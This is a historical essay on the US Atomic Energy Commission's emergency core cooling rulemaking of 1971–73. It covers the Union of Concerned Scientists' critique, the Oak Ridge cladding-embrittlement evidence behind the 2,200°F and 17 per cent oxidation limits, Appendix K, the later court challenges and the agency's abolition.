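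George Kavanagh, the official above Shaw, gave Congress a more forgiving account in 1967. He said that researchers are always disappointed when the regulator still has questions after a long and costly experiment, and that the regulator is always disappointed that they take so long and don't produce an answer he can completely accept. He thought the system was working well because both sides wanted reactors to be safe.

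Much of this is true, and any regulator that relies on someone else's laboratory will have the same trouble. But it doesn't explain why one side set the budget and the other had to ask for the schedule. Shaw's division also wasn't responsible for every failure to pass information on. At the meeting where Rosen spoke, David Okrent of the advisory committee complained that the regulatory staff had not arranged for members to get copies of a May 1970 report on water-cooled reactor safety that raised questions about boiling-water reactors.

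The same meeting gave a small example of how nobody could end up responsible for answering a safety question. A Dr O'Reilly thought that Westinghouse, not the AEC's reactor development division, should have the main burden of proof on some of the matters Morris had raised. Hanauer said that some manufacturers were trying to influence the division's research programme. The manufacturers expected the AEC to pay.

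### Did dissent cost anyone a job?

Researchers had a reason to be careful about what they said, because the division controlled their research money. A laboratory manager who testified against the AEC's position would still have to ask the AEC for the next year's budget. Such pressure can work without anyone making a threat, which makes it very hard to document.

Walker attributes the Idaho lay-offs of 1971 to a shortage of money. Although the contractor was planning them within weeks of reporting the semiscale results, which looks suspicious, the research cuts had begun long before the tests. Hanauer, whose task force was investigating those results, "complained bitterly" about losing the researchers, so if somebody was punishing them, the regulators were not involved. More likely, the people who allocated the money thought other work was more important, chiefly the breeder reactor.

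It is harder to establish whether speaking up damaged the careers of Cottrell, the laboratory witnesses and the two staff dissenters. The staff presented critical witnesses and published critical views, which is evidence against a general policy of silencing people. But anyone who spoke up could still have lost a grant or a promotion later, especially a researcher funded by a different part of the agency. Some engineers resigned in protest from 1974 on, after the hearing ended.

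### Papers that came out after the hearing

The most dramatic documents were about the consequences of an accident. In 1965 Brookhaven National Laboratory updated its 1957 estimate of the worst accident at a large plant to cover the bigger reactors that companies were starting to order. The estimate of deaths rose from 3,400 to 45,000, and the contaminated area might be the size of Pennsylvania, according to Ford, who cites *Safe Enough?*, a 2021 book by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, Thomas Wellock. The AEC decided not to publish the update.

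About 200 papers on the study, dating from 1964 to 1966, reached the AEC's public document room in 1973. Ford credits Myron Cherry, the Chicago lawyer who represented CNI, with demanding the study's release. Beyea and von Hippel refer more generally to lawsuits and threats of lawsuits under the Freedom of Information Act. Ford ran UCS from 1972 to 1979 and is hardly a neutral source, but the main facts come from the regulator's own historian.

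These papers strengthen the case for UCS's July 1971 report, which had warned of a peacetime catastrophe that might exceed anything the nation had known. The AEC's unpublished estimate of deaths supported that warning, though its published estimate did not. UCS could not have cited an estimate it had not seen, and it still had no good evidence that such an accident was likely. But the AEC was letting the public argue about the old estimate while it had a much larger one in its files.

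CNI could not have made much use of the study in the hearing even if it had arrived in time, because the board had barred discussion of the consequences of an accident. The study instead affected public opinion. In November 1974 David Burnham of the *New York Times* wrote about the AEC's files under the headline "A.E.C. Files Show Effort to Conceal Safety Perils".

According to Ford, Samuel Jensch, who chaired the Indian Point II licensing board, later wrote that many plants might not have got their licences if the government had been open about its internal concerns. His opinion deserves some weight because he had himself held up a licence on much less information. One of those internal concerns appears in a late-1960s draft by the advisory committee, which warned that without new emergency cooling technology, future reactors were "suitable only for rural or remote sites". The draft was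 apparently the letter that the commissioners persuaded the committee not to send.

Hanauer's "nugget file" is less impressive evidence. It held reports of mishaps at nuclear plants that he had collected over the years. In October 1979, seven months after the Three Mile Island accident, UCS's deputy director, Carla Johnston, read excerpts to about twenty students at Radcliffe while arguing for stricter regulation and an eventual end to nuclear power. The Harvard Crimson (1979) called the file "a government report on nuclear accidents", which made one engineer's collection sound like an official finding.

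A file like this is useful for learning what can go wrong, but it can't show how often, because it doesn't record the days when nothing failed. To calculate a rate, a reader would need to know how many plants had been running, for how long, and how many similar incidents Hanauer had left out.

In 1982 Ford published *The Cult of the Atom*, whose subtitle referred to the AEC's secret papers. Kirkus Reviews described the book as drawing on newly declassified documents and interviews with past and present staff, and found its story of overconfidence convincing. *The War against the Atom*, a review of several books on nuclear power, agreed with Ford that secrecy meant for weapons had also shielded civilian reactors from open scientific criticism. This may explain the AEC's habits well, but it does not fit the emergency cooling papers very well, since the obstacle there was mostly officials' ordinary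 reluctance to show outsiders their internal advice.

### What reporters made of it

Few people would read 22,000 pages of transcript, so the public learned about the dissent mostly through journalists. Aaserud dates the first coverage of UCS's critique to 27 July 1971. In 1972 Robert Gillette wrote a four-part series on nuclear safety for *Science*, covering the roots of the dissent, the delays in research, the critics' charge of a conflict of interest and the barriers to communication. Researchers in every field read *Science*, and many of them would have paid little attention to a pamphlet from a small group in Cambridge.

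Time also covered the hearing for general readers. It reported that nuclear critics had disputed the AEC's claims at Bethesda, Maryland, and that recent evidence had made the agency's position less secure than it sounded. This summary was fair, and more careful than UCS's own statement that the cooling systems were likely to fail.

### How much the dissent proves

The regulatory staff answered that anyone should expect "shadings of technical opinion" on a complicated subject. They had a point. When several dozen engineers study an accident that has never happened, some will be more worried than others, and a critic who can search tens of thousands of pages will find what the worried ones wrote. The reader then sees five alarming memos and none of the routine ones in which an engineer checked a calculation and found it acceptable.

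Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge for many years, had a related complaint about public debate. Dixon's *Scientists and Education* quotes him on an "escalation of contingency," in which public discussion makes an unlikely event seem much more plausible than the experts who raised it intended. This could easily have happened to the letter from Cottrell, who worked at Weinberg's laboratory. He had described conditions under which a limit might not be strict enough, but on the evening news it might have sounded as though Oak Ridge expected a meltdown.

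In *Advice and Dissent*, the physicists Primack and von Hippel (1974) drew nearly the opposite lesson from disputes over reactors, a supersonic airliner, missile defence, pesticides and several other technologies. They report that in every case officials had ignored or publicly misrepresented much of the most important technical advice, and that public information and scientists' public activities had influenced the outcomes much more than confidential advice. They told citizens to be sceptical when an agency cites unnamed experts, and to demand the facts and analyses instead.

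All their cases had become national controversies, so the cases cannot show how often officials quietly take good advice. Still, their rule about unnamed experts is sound, and it also applies to Kendall's claim that the AEC's experts were "virtually unanimous".

People could also agree about the gaps in knowledge and disagree about what to do. The Federation of American Scientists' *American Physical Society Reports on Light-Water Reactor Safety* (1975) summarises a year-long study by a committee of physicists. The committee called the safety record of American light-water reactors "excellent" and found no reason for "substantial short-range concern" about an accident, but it also wanted a major continuing effort to make them safer. An expert who admitted to a lawyer that the programs were unproven might have held much the same view, and readers could not tell from a short quotation from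 the transcript.

Whether the dissenters' objections were good matters more than how many dissenters there were, or that there were any. The best available evidence is the staff's own behaviour. In April 1973 it proposed lowering the temperature limit to 2,200°F (1,204°C) and adding a separate limit on oxidation, citing experiments on brittle cladding. It also proposed that every calculation account for swollen and ruptured fuel tubes. These changes at least partly addressed the two worries in Cottrell's letter. The letter may not have caused them, since the staff had other testimony on the same points, but Oak Ridge had been right to object. The staff did not accept Rosen's more basic doubt. It proposed better computer programs, which companies would go on using to show that their plants were safe.

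## The final rule of December 1973 and what the critics won

The commissioners took eight months to act on the staff's April 1973 proposal. They heard oral argument from the seven main participants on 9 October and issued their rule on 28 December, with a 140-page opinion. The Federal Register, the government's daily record of new regulations, printed the rule a week later. The rule set five limits that a reactor's emergency cooling had to meet after a pipe break, and its Appendix K told owners how to calculate whether the cooling met those limits.

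| | Interim criteria, June 1971 | UCS, July and October 1971 | Staff proposal, April 1973 | Final rule, December 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hottest cladding | 2,300°F | Limit too high | 2,200°F | 2,200°F |
| Oxidation at the worst spot | No number | No number | 17% of wall thickness | 17% of wall thickness |
| Reaction across the whole core | 1% of cladding | No number | 1% of cladding | 1% of cladding |
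| Shape of the core | Must stay coolable | Rule "vague and meaningless" | Must stay coolable, with swelling calculated | Same as April |
| Long-term cooling | Required | No separate demand | Required | Required |
| Computer programs | Approved models | "Highly inadequate" | Better models | Better models, fully documented |
| Licensing | Continues | No new operating licences until resolved | Continues; new analysis in 4 months | Continues; new analysis in 6 months, or longer with good cause |

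The commissioners adopted the staff's five limits almost word for word. They changed more in the instructions for the calculation and in the deadlines.

### The five limits

The rule capped the calculated temperature at the hottest point on the hottest fuel rod at 2,200°F (1,204°C). In its closing statement, the Atomic Energy Commission's staff conceded that the old limit of 2,300°F was low enough to prevent melting and control the heat from the reaction between zirconium and steam, but it wanted the lower figure because of brittleness.

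Oxidation could not exceed 17 per cent of the cladding's thickness at any point. Some of the oxygen that cladding absorbs forms oxide on the surface and some dissolves in the metal underneath, but owners had to count all of it as if it had formed oxide. If the calculation predicted that a tube would burst, they also had to count oxidation on the inside from the moment of the burst.

The hydrogen limit restated the old 1 per cent limit on reacted cladding. Combustion Engineering, one of the four manufacturers, wanted to drop it because a core that met the limits at its hottest spot had always met the hydrogen limit easily. The staff kept it because manufacturers were evening out the power across their cores. More of the cladding would then run close to the hottest temperature, and the whole core could produce more hydrogen.

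The core also had to keep a shape that was "amenable to cooling", and after the emergency its temperature had to stay "acceptably low" for as long as the fuel gave off significant heat. The rule set no number for either limit. UCS had called the earlier wording on the core's shape vague, and the new wording was no more exact. The AEC was more precise in other requirements, which limited temperature and oxidation so that the tubes would not shatter and made owners calculate how far the tubes would swell.

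### How squeezed rings set the temperature limit

Most of the evidence on brittleness came from D. O. Hobson at Oak Ridge. Two specialists in reactor fuel, Hache and Chung, in *The History of LOCA Embrittlement Criteria*, reconstruct how the AEC used it. ("LOCA" is the industry's abbreviation for a loss-of-coolant accident.)

Hobson heated tubes of Zircaloy, the zirconium alloy used for cladding, in steam that reached both the inside and the outside, then quenched them in water and cut them into short rings. At temperatures between 23 and 150°C, he either squeezed each ring slowly, by up to 3.8 millimetres, or struck it with a sudden load. He then fitted the broken pieces back together and examined their shape and the fracture surfaces to judge whether the metal had bent before it broke. A ring that snapped without bending had zero ductility.

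Steam turns the surface of a tube into brittle oxide. Just beneath, oxygen soaks into the metal and forms a second brittle layer. Only the metal in the middle of the wall can still bend and carry a load. For tubes oxidised at 2,200°F or below, Hobson could predict brittleness fairly well from this middle layer's share of the wall.

The prediction failed at 2,400°F (1,315°C). Six samples spent only two minutes at that temperature, and the middle layer still made up more than 65 per cent of their walls, but all six broke without bending. Hotter zirconium can dissolve more oxygen, and the middle layer becomes brittle near room temperature when it contains more than about 0.7 per cent oxygen by weight. It can absorb that much at 2,400°F but not at 2,200°F. The thickness of the outer layers therefore did not predict the breaks, because the middle layer, which was assumed to be sound, had become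 brittle.

The six samples apparently came from a single tube, so they were weak evidence for a national limit. All four manufacturers and the utilities said the evidence did not justify 2,200°F. Babcock & Wilcox argued that the samples had been hotter than Oak Ridge reported. The staff agreed that this objection had some merit and said that future experimenters should measure the sample's temperature instead of inferring it from the heater. But Oak Ridge's reaction rates agreed well with those of other laboratories, so a large error was unlikely. Hardness measurements and some of the manufacturers' own results also suggested that cladding became weaker as the exposure temperature rose. According to *Zircaloy* (1977), a paper on the research that followed, the AEC chose cautious temperature limits because the existing data were so scattered.

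The commissioners also had evidence from quench tests, which looked better for the industry. Experimenters oxidised cladding and cooled it suddenly with water to see whether it cracked, and the results suggested that 2,200°F left some margin. In passages that Hache and Chung quote, the commissioners called these tests "reassuring" but refused to base licences on them, because that would have required detailed knowledge of what happens inside a core during an accident, including every force on the tubes. They preferred to require cladding that could still bend. UCS had argued much the same since 1971, saying that a regulator should not give credit for knowledge that nobody has.

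### Why 17 per cent needs the right equation

In October 1972 the staff proposed limiting the two brittle layers to a combined 44 per cent of the original wall's thickness. When Hobson slowly squeezed his rings at 275°F (135°C), roughly the temperature at which water boils in a refilling core, they lost their ductility at about that point. But two methods of calculating how thick the layers would be, both fitted to the same Oak Ridge data, gave noticeably different answers.

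So in April the staff switched to total oxidation and told owners to calculate it with an equation that L. Baker and L. C. Just had published in 1962:

w² = 33.3 × 10⁶ × t × exp(−45,500 / RT)

Here w is the zirconium that has reacted, in milligrams per square centimetre of surface, and t is the time in seconds. T is the temperature in kelvins, and R is the gas constant, 1.987 calories per mole per kelvin.

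For a tube with a wall 0.635 mm thick and steam on both sides, the limit of 17 per cent of the wall is 0.108 mm, or 0.054 mm from each side. A square centimetre of Zircaloy 0.054 mm thick weighs about 35.4 milligrams, so the tube reaches the limit when w² is about 1,250. According to the equation, w² rises by about 6.2 a second at 2,200°F (1,478 kelvins), and the tube reaches the limit in about 200 seconds. At 2,300°F, w² rises by about 10.9 a second, and the tube reaches the limit in about 115 seconds.

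| Condition of the tube | Time to 17% at 2,200°F | Time to 17% at 2,300°F |
|---|---|---|
| Intact, steam on the outside only | 810 seconds | 460 seconds |
| Steam on both sides | 200 seconds | 115 seconds |
| Burst, steam on both sides, circumference half as large again | 90 seconds | 50 seconds |

The last row shows why swelling mattered so much to the critics. When a tube swells by half, its wall thins to two-thirds of its original thickness, and once the tube bursts, steam also reacts with its inner surface. These two effects cut the time to the limit by a factor of nine. A calculation that treated the tube as intact would leave out both.

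The oxidation limit also restricted how long cladding could stay hot, which the interim criteria had not done. Oak Ridge had seen cladding turn brittle after 35 minutes at 1,950°F. At that temperature, with steam on both sides, the tube in the example reaches the 17 per cent limit in about 17 minutes.

When oxidation was calculated this way, a limit of 17 per cent separated the sound samples from the broken ones fairly well. According to the Atomic Energy Commission's staff, every ring that Oak Ridge squeezed slowly at more than 200°F (93°C) kept some ductility if its calculated oxidation was below the limit. Combustion Engineering's samples failed only above that limit. In an older set of quench tests, two samples broke at about 19 and 30 per cent, while another survived at about 20 per cent.

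The 17 per cent limit is tied to the Baker-Just equation, however, which overestimates oxidation at high temperatures. The later Cathcart-Pawel equation is more accurate. It gives only about 13 per cent for the 200-second exposure at 2,200°F, and it would let the same tube stay at that temperature for about 340 seconds before reaching 17 per cent. The six brittle samples from Oak Ridge, after two minutes at 2,400°F, fail the limit under Baker-Just, which puts their oxidation at more than 20 per cent, but pass under Cathcart-Pawel, which puts it at only 15 or 16 per cent. As Hache and Chung point out, a regulator using the better equation would have needed a lower limit. Changing the equation without lowering the limit could make the rule less safe.

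### What Appendix K required

Appendix K required owners to assume unfavourable starting conditions, with the reactor having run indefinitely at 102 per cent of its licensed power and its heat distributed as unevenly as its licence allowed. They also had to add 20 per cent to the decay heat given in a standard that the American Nuclear Society had proposed in 1971.

Reactor owners then had to analyse a range of pipe breaks, up to a complete break of the largest pipe, and assume the most damaging single failure in the emergency equipment. For a break in a pressurised-water reactor's inlet pipe, they still had to subtract the emergency water that bypassed the core. If water rose through the core of such a reactor at less than an inch per second, they had to assume that only steam cooled the fuel and allow for any channels narrowed by swollen fuel tubes.

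Every model now had to predict when tubes would swell and burst, without underestimating either effect. Owners had to use the results in their calculations of heat transfer, oxidation and hydrogen. If the cladding got hottest or oxidised most at the burst, they had to apply the temperature and oxidation limits there. The AEC considered this the most important change in the models.

The rule also set standards for the computer programs. Owners had to give the AEC a complete listing of each program and a description detailed enough for a technical review. They had to show that the results did not depend on how finely the program divided up the reactor or the time, and test how much the results changed when they varied uncertain inputs. They had to report any revision that changed the calculated cladding temperature by more than 20°F. They also had to compare predictions with experiments "to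 the extent practicable". That qualification was sensible, but it was a large one because LOFT was still unfinished.

These requirements gave the AEC's reviewers much more to check than before. Outsiders gained less, because some of the material was secret. One heat-transfer formula accepted in Appendix K came from a private General Electric report, and another came from proprietary Westinghouse testimony.

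The commissioners believed the cautious assumptions added up to a large margin. They thought the treatment of heat removal during blowdown alone probably overstated the heat left in the fuel by the equivalent of several hundred degrees Fahrenheit. But they said there was no accepted way to calculate that heat removal more accurately. The size of the margin was therefore still partly a matter of judgement, and Rosen's doubt about calculations for large breaks remained.

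### What plants had to do

Owners of operating plants had until early August 1974 to submit a new analysis and any changes to their operating limits that it showed were needed. From the day they submitted it, they had to obey both the old limits and the proposed ones. This was a good arrangement because a slow review by the AEC could not delay the protection.

The staff had proposed four months for the analysis, but the commissioners allowed six. A plant's owner could ask for more time by explaining under oath why the work was unfinished. The owner could also ask for a temporary exemption from the new operating limits by showing that it would be in the public interest. The AEC had to publish these requests and invite comments. It could go on issuing construction permits under the interim criteria until 28 December 1974, but plants built under those permits had to meet the new rule before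 they could operate.

The rule did not order any plant to shut down. Owners whose calculated temperatures were too high could reduce the power of the whole reactor or of its hottest parts. According to a later staff paper for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the calculations led in many cases to operating limits, such as a limit on the peak power at any one place in the core. The reviews took most of 1974. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Evaluation Models for Commission Criteria for Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (1974) records that the committee completed its own review of the new models at a meeting in mid-November.

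### How much of this did UCS win?

UCS attacked the interim criteria in 1971, and the AEC tightened them in 1973. The hearing record supports giving UCS only part of the credit for the change.

The 2,200°F limit came from laboratory results. UCS and William Cottrell's staff at Oak Ridge had both doubted a limit of 2,300°F in 1971, but neither had those results, which were still new when the Atomic Energy Commission's staff proposed 2,200°F in testimony dated 26 October 1972. The Commission's staff later tabulated the limits that participants had recommended, listing the utilities, the four manufacturers and itself, but not CNI. The industry's figures ranged from 2,300°F to 2,700°F.

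UCS has an even weaker claim to the oxidation limit, because industry had already come close to agreeing on one. The utilities suggested 12 to 17 per cent, Babcock & Wilcox suggested 19, and Westinghouse's preferred measure worked out at about 16. The commissioners commented on the "remarkable uniformity of opinion". The staff also said that the interim policy of June 1971 had anticipated a combined limit on temperature and oxidation, which would mean the idea predated both UCS reports. The staff had an interest in saying so, but their claim is believable because Oak Ridge had already shown that time mattered as well as temperature.

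UCS deserves a real share of the credit for the rule's treatment of swelling. It had objected in October 1971 to calculations that assumed undamaged tubes, and CNI pressed the point through the hearing. The AEC eventually required almost exactly the kind of calculation the objection called for. But CNI relied heavily on Oak Ridge's work, and Oak Ridge had raised the problem with the AEC directly. Without UCS, the regulators would still have had Cottrell's letter on file, though they would have had less reason to answer it in public.

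In answer to CNI's written questions, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards called the 0.8 factor for coolant flow arbitrary, and the AEC dropped it. The committee's answer probably did not cause the change, because it was dated 27 October 1972, a day after the staff filed testimony that, by the staff's own account, foreshadowed its main changes. CNI's earlier questioning of witnesses may have contributed, since the staff had been listening to it for months.

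The rule treated the FLECHT experiments, which CNI had also raised with the committee, similarly. Appendix K let owners use the data but declared the existing formulas based on them "not acceptable" and required proof that any replacement was cautious enough. CNI had been right to question these tests, but some of the staff's own experts had been doing so since 1971.

The AEC also wrote fuel densification into Appendix K. Densification shrinks the uranium pellets and can widen the gap between them and the cladding, so the fuel holds more heat when an accident begins. CNI had wanted the AEC to address densification, but the advisory committee had too, so CNI was at most one of several influences.

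Questioning sometimes weakened the case for a stricter limit. In October 1972 the AEC staff had given another reason for choosing 2,200°F, which was that zirconium might form damaging mixtures with nickel or iron from neighbouring parts above that temperature. Under questioning, the staff conceded that 2,300°F would be low enough to limit this damage.

The intervenors' largest achievement was probably the hearing. The staff acknowledged that the AEC held it partly in response to requests. The hearing required the staff to defend each number in writing and explain why it disagreed with its own consultants. CNI also changed what counted as a moderate position. The staff described the range of views as running from a limit of 2,700°F to a virtual moratorium on licensing. Without CNI, the staff would have faced only the manufacturers and utilities. It would have been the most cautious party,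 and 2,200°F would have been the extreme proposal.

No one can know whether the staff would have kept that figure without CNI. The brittle samples would have existed anyway, and the staff said it would review new information as it arrived. But regulators had known about doubts over emergency cooling since 1967 and kept issuing permits, so good data did not guarantee quick action.

### What the AEC refused

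The AEC did not meet UCS's main demand of July 1971, which was to stop licensing reactors. It also defined a loss-of-coolant accident as a break in a pipe, so the rule did not cover a burst pressure vessel, one of the subjects CNI had tried to raise.

CNI lost its strongest claim about swollen tubes. It had told the board that blocked channels could lead to an "uncontrollable event", citing Oak Ridge calculations in which swelling blocked more than 100 per cent of a channel. Oak Ridge's witnesses testified that their tests and analyses assumed static conditions, but that a real accident would need a dynamic analysis. Westinghouse listed errors in the calculations. The staff concluded that even if swelling blocked 60 per cent of the flow area at one level of the core, the total flow would hardly change, though the hottest channels needed an allowance. It therefore rejected a proposal to add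 a fixed penalty to the calculated temperature and told owners to calculate the effect instead. By its closing statement, CNI was making the more defensible argument that nobody knew enough about the extent of the blockage or its consequences.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards wanted better cooling systems, but neither the staff nor the commissioners put this into the rule. Its *Report on Acceptance Criteria for Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (1973), sent on 10 September to the AEC's new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, called the staff's proposal acceptable and an improvement on the interim criteria. But the committee said designers should look for practical improvements whether or not a plant already met the limits. It wanted "significantly improved" emergency cooling in reactors whose owners had applied for construction permits after 7 January 1972, and a major part of the research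 directed at improving the systems. It also asked for less commercial secrecy, because secrecy was slowing the development of the technical evidence.

As one example, the committee suggested systems with so much water, and so many separate ways of delivering it, that reviewers could judge them without very complex calculations. This answered Rosen's doubt better than an improved computer program would have, because the public's safety would depend less on the program being right. It would also have cost the manufacturers more. The AEC instead set limits on performance and let owners decide how to meet them, so an owner could comply by refining the analysis or reducing power, without changing the pumps or pipes.

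Finlayson's *Assessment of emergency core cooling system effectiveness* (1975), an independent review of the hearing record done at the California Institute of Technology, also found the rule incomplete. Finlayson thought the speed at which water refilled the core was especially important, and recommended that the AEC set a minimum for that speed or for the rate at which the water removed heat. He also called for large-scale tests and better designs. He took comments on his draft from both sides of the dispute, including Ford and Kendall and engineers at General Electric and Westinghouse.

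UCS's own 1974 assessment is less useful as a verdict on the final rule. *An assessment of the emergency core cooling systems rulemaking hearing* (Ford and Kendall, 1974) has the subtitle "concluding statement - safety phase", which suggests that it is largely the case CNI made before the commissioners decided. In the foreword, Ford and Kendall call the hearing "a watershed event", which is a fair claim but doesn't show what they thought of the 2,200°F limit.

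## Courts, Congress and the reactor risk study, 1973–79

On 31 May 1973, while the commissioners were still considering the final rule, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the environmental group Friends of the Earth sued to shut down twenty operating reactors. Myron Cherry, CNI's lawyer, represented them. They lost, and UCS lost its own court challenge to the Pilgrim licence. Critics had more success with Congress, which abolished the AEC in 1974. One congressman's doubts later led the AEC's successor to disown part of the government's main study of reactor risk.

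### The suit against twenty reactors

Nader's side argued that the AEC could not lawfully let a reactor run without a "definitive finding of safety", and that meeting the interim criteria did not amount to one. As evidence, they cited selected doubts that experts had expressed at the national hearing. General Electric and nineteen utilities joined the case to oppose them.

Judge John Pratt heard the argument on 28 June and dismissed the suit the same day, reading from a memorandum he had written since the lunch break. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. Ray* (1973), most of his reasons were procedural. The plaintiffs had not intervened in any of the twenty licensing cases, taken part in the national hearing or asked the AEC to change its rule. The AEC had therefore made no decision on their complaint for him to review. Congress had in any case reserved such reviews for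 the appeals courts. On the main question, he held that the law required "reasonable assurance" of adequate protection, and that the AEC had to judge what was reasonable at any given time.

Cherry had spent much of 1972 in a hearing, but he sued for clients who had stayed out of it. His reason is unclear, though a judge would probably have told CNI to wait for the final rule.

Nader and Friends of the Earth then petitioned the AEC for the same shutdown, using the same affidavits. The commissioners refused, writing that "we do not live in a risk-less society". They also made the fair and more damaging point that none of the experts the petitioners relied on had called for a shutdown.

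The petitioners argued on appeal that the interim criteria conflicted with Criterion 35, a general design rule the AEC had adopted in February 1971 that required "abundant emergency core cooling". An agency has to obey its own rules, and if the interim criteria did not ensure effective cooling, a plant could meet them and still violate Criterion 35. The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument on 30 May 1975. It held that the interim criteria spelled out what the AEC meant by "abundant", so a plant that met them also met Criterion 35.

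The judges also reasoned that if critical testimony at a hearing on stricter rules could force existing plants to close, an agency would have good reason never to hold such a hearing. They added that people who don't take part in a rulemaking cannot expect a court to reopen it for them later.

The court was less careful with the evidence. It wrote that the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had given the interim criteria "unqualified support". The committee did think the criteria good enough for the time being, which was enough to support the court's ruling, but its letters and sworn answers were full of qualifications.

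### Pilgrim on appeal

UCS had a better claim to be heard because it had fought the Pilgrim licence from the start. It gave the D.C. Circuit ten reasons to overturn the licence, and the court rejected all ten in 1974.

In one of them, UCS said the licensing board should have weighed all the safety evidence for itself, including evidence nobody had disputed, instead of relying on the regulatory staff, who were UCS's opponents in the case. Judge McGowan replied that Congress had meant the board to check whether the staff's review was thorough, and that two technical members could not repeat many months of work. He was surely right about the workload, but this limited role meant the board was unlikely to look for problems that intervenors had missed.

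UCS also argued that the AEC should have withheld the licence, or limited Pilgrim's power, until the national hearing was over. McGowan answered that this would let any intervenor impose a moratorium just by challenging a rule.

UCS relied on two documents to show that the AEC had known the interim criteria were inadequate. One was a letter from Oak Ridge about brittle cladding. The other was a February 1971 memorandum from the director of the reactor development division, the post that Milton Shaw held. In it, the director told the AEC's general manager that there was "no assurance" yet that emergency water would reach the core at the intended rate before the fuel melted. The admission is notable because Shaw complained that people had made too much of the semiscale results. But the director was discussing a research proposal from General Electric, and officials deciding whether to fund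 research tend to emphasize what they don't know.

Neither document persuaded McGowan. The Oak Ridge letter showed that experts disagreed, and the memorandum was older than the interim criteria. In announcing those criteria, the AEC had admitted that it could not predict an accident in detail and had said it would make up for this with cautious assumptions. McGowan wrote that scientists are rarely unanimous, and that a court that demanded unanimity would be replacing the AEC's judgement with that of UCS. But he allowed that if UCS had produced substantial evidence against the criteria, the court would have had to consider whether the AEC had abused its discretion, and might have drawn "darker inferences" from the way the AEC had announced them.

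McGowan also saw no reason to doubt that a loss-of-coolant accident was improbable. The AEC thus benefited from a claim that the board at the national hearing had refused to let CNI contest.

UCS made one small gain in the case. McGowan wrote that the AEC would have to compare Pilgrim's environmental costs and benefits again if the new cooling rule forced a significant cut in the plant's power.

### Why the judges deferred

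The same court had been willing to rule against the AEC on other matters. In July 1971, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, it held that the agency's reading of the new National Environmental Policy Act made "a mockery of the Act". The law required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their actions, but the AEC had decided to rely on other agencies' environmental assessments and to let its licensing boards ignore the subject unless somebody raised it. A judge could see that these procedures fell short of the statute without knowing anything about reactors.

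The Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, required the AEC to decide whether a plant was safe enough. To overrule that decision, judges would have had to form their own view of steam flow and brittle zirconium. In the second Nader case they asked only whether the AEC's decision was "arbitrary" or "capricious", a test that an agency with dozens of qualified engineers on its side can nearly always pass. The expert dissent that had embarrassed the AEC at the hearing therefore helped critics little in court, where they had to show that no reasonable regulator could have sided with the majority.

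This deference is defensible, because judges lack expertise in reactor engineering. But it depends on the agency using its expertise impartially, which the critics disputed. Lawsuits served them better when the law imposed a specific duty, such as considering the environment or handing over records. They had more influence on the technical question earlier, in the AEC's own hearing, where the staff had to answer them and could still change the rule. Their remaining complaint, that a promoter of nuclear power should not judge its safety, was a matter for Congress.

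### The end of the AEC

The AEC had been changing since 1971. When Glenn Seaborg resigned that July, President Nixon replaced him with James Schlesinger, an economist from the budget office. In October Schlesinger told an industry meeting in Florida not to expect the AEC "to fight the industry's political, social, and commercial battles". Walker and Wellock call the speech a sharp break with the agency's past. The new head of regulation, Manning Muntzing, came from the telephone industry.

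Dixy Lee Ray, a marine biologist who became chairman in 1973, made the most important change for emergency cooling when she moved safety research from Shaw's division to a new one under Herbert Kouts, a physicist from Brookhaven. Shaw resigned soon afterwards. Critics had reason to welcome the change, as did the regulators and the advisory committee, who had been complaining about Shaw's priorities for years.

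In October 1974 Congress passed the Energy Reorganization Act, which abolished the AEC the following January. The AEC's development work went to the Energy Research and Development Administration, and its regulatory work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

The cooling dispute was one cause of the AEC's split, and probably not the main one. People had suggested separating promotion from regulation soon after Congress combined them in 1954. An article by the historian Thomas Wellock for the American Nuclear Society describes proposals in Congress and the White House, already circulating before the national hearing opened, to fold the AEC into a larger energy agency. In June 1973 Nixon proposed a separate nuclear regulator. UCS wanted licensing to stop, but Nixon wanted plants licensed faster, which is largely why the matter became urgent when the Arab oil embargo began that October.

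The AEC had also lost public trust over several other issues. Environmentalists had attacked it over the warm water that plants discharged into rivers and over its radiation limits. In 1970 it announced plans to store nuclear waste in an abandoned salt mine at Lyons, Kansas, without thoroughly studying the geology. The state geologist and other scientists objected, and the plan collapsed in 1972 when they proved right. A group could have used Lyons as easily as emergency cooling to show that the AEC promoted projects before checking them.

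The hearing still damaged the AEC. Opponents accused the agency of stifling staff witnesses who disagreed with its position, and Wellock writes that even members of the Joint Committee, its old protector, expressed interest in breaking it up. The split would probably have happened without UCS, but the hearing made it much harder to defend keeping the agency whole.

William Anders, the NRC's first chairman, told Congress that the new agency must be neither an apologist for nuclear power nor an antagonist of it (House Committee on Interior and Insular Affairs, *Oversight Hearings on Nuclear Energy*, 1975). He also said that nearly half of its fiscal 1976 budget would go to research, mostly on reactor safety. Regulators who had once begged Shaw's division for test results could now pay for experiments themselves. Much else stayed the same, since the NRC took over the AEC's regulatory staff and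 rules.

By the time of the hearings, the Joint Committee was no longer the only congressional committee overseeing nuclear power. Morris Udall of Arizona chaired a House subcommittee that heard from Nader, Ford and Kendall as well as from the NRC and the industry.

### The engineers who quit

A few weeks before Congress passed the act, UCS gained a specialist in emergency cooling, which it had lacked in 1971. Carl Hocevar had worked at the Idaho laboratory for seven years and was the principal author of THETA1-B, a computer program that the AEC accepted for predicting how hot a fuel rod would get in a loss-of-coolant accident. He resigned on 21 September 1974 and went to work for UCS. In his resignation letter to Ray (available online as *AEC Letter*), he wrote that he could not express his concerns freely as an employee of the AEC's contractor.

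Hocevar said that in 1971 the AEC had adopted the methods he and his colleagues developed but "completely ignored" their reports on the methods' serious limitations. He called the resulting predictions "shaky and unproven" and thought the country should consider halting all construction of nuclear plants. His criticism carried weight because he had written one of the programs. But the AEC had never claimed that the programs could describe an accident realistically. It relied on cautious assumptions to make up for their faults, and other specialists disagreed with Hocevar about whether that was enough.

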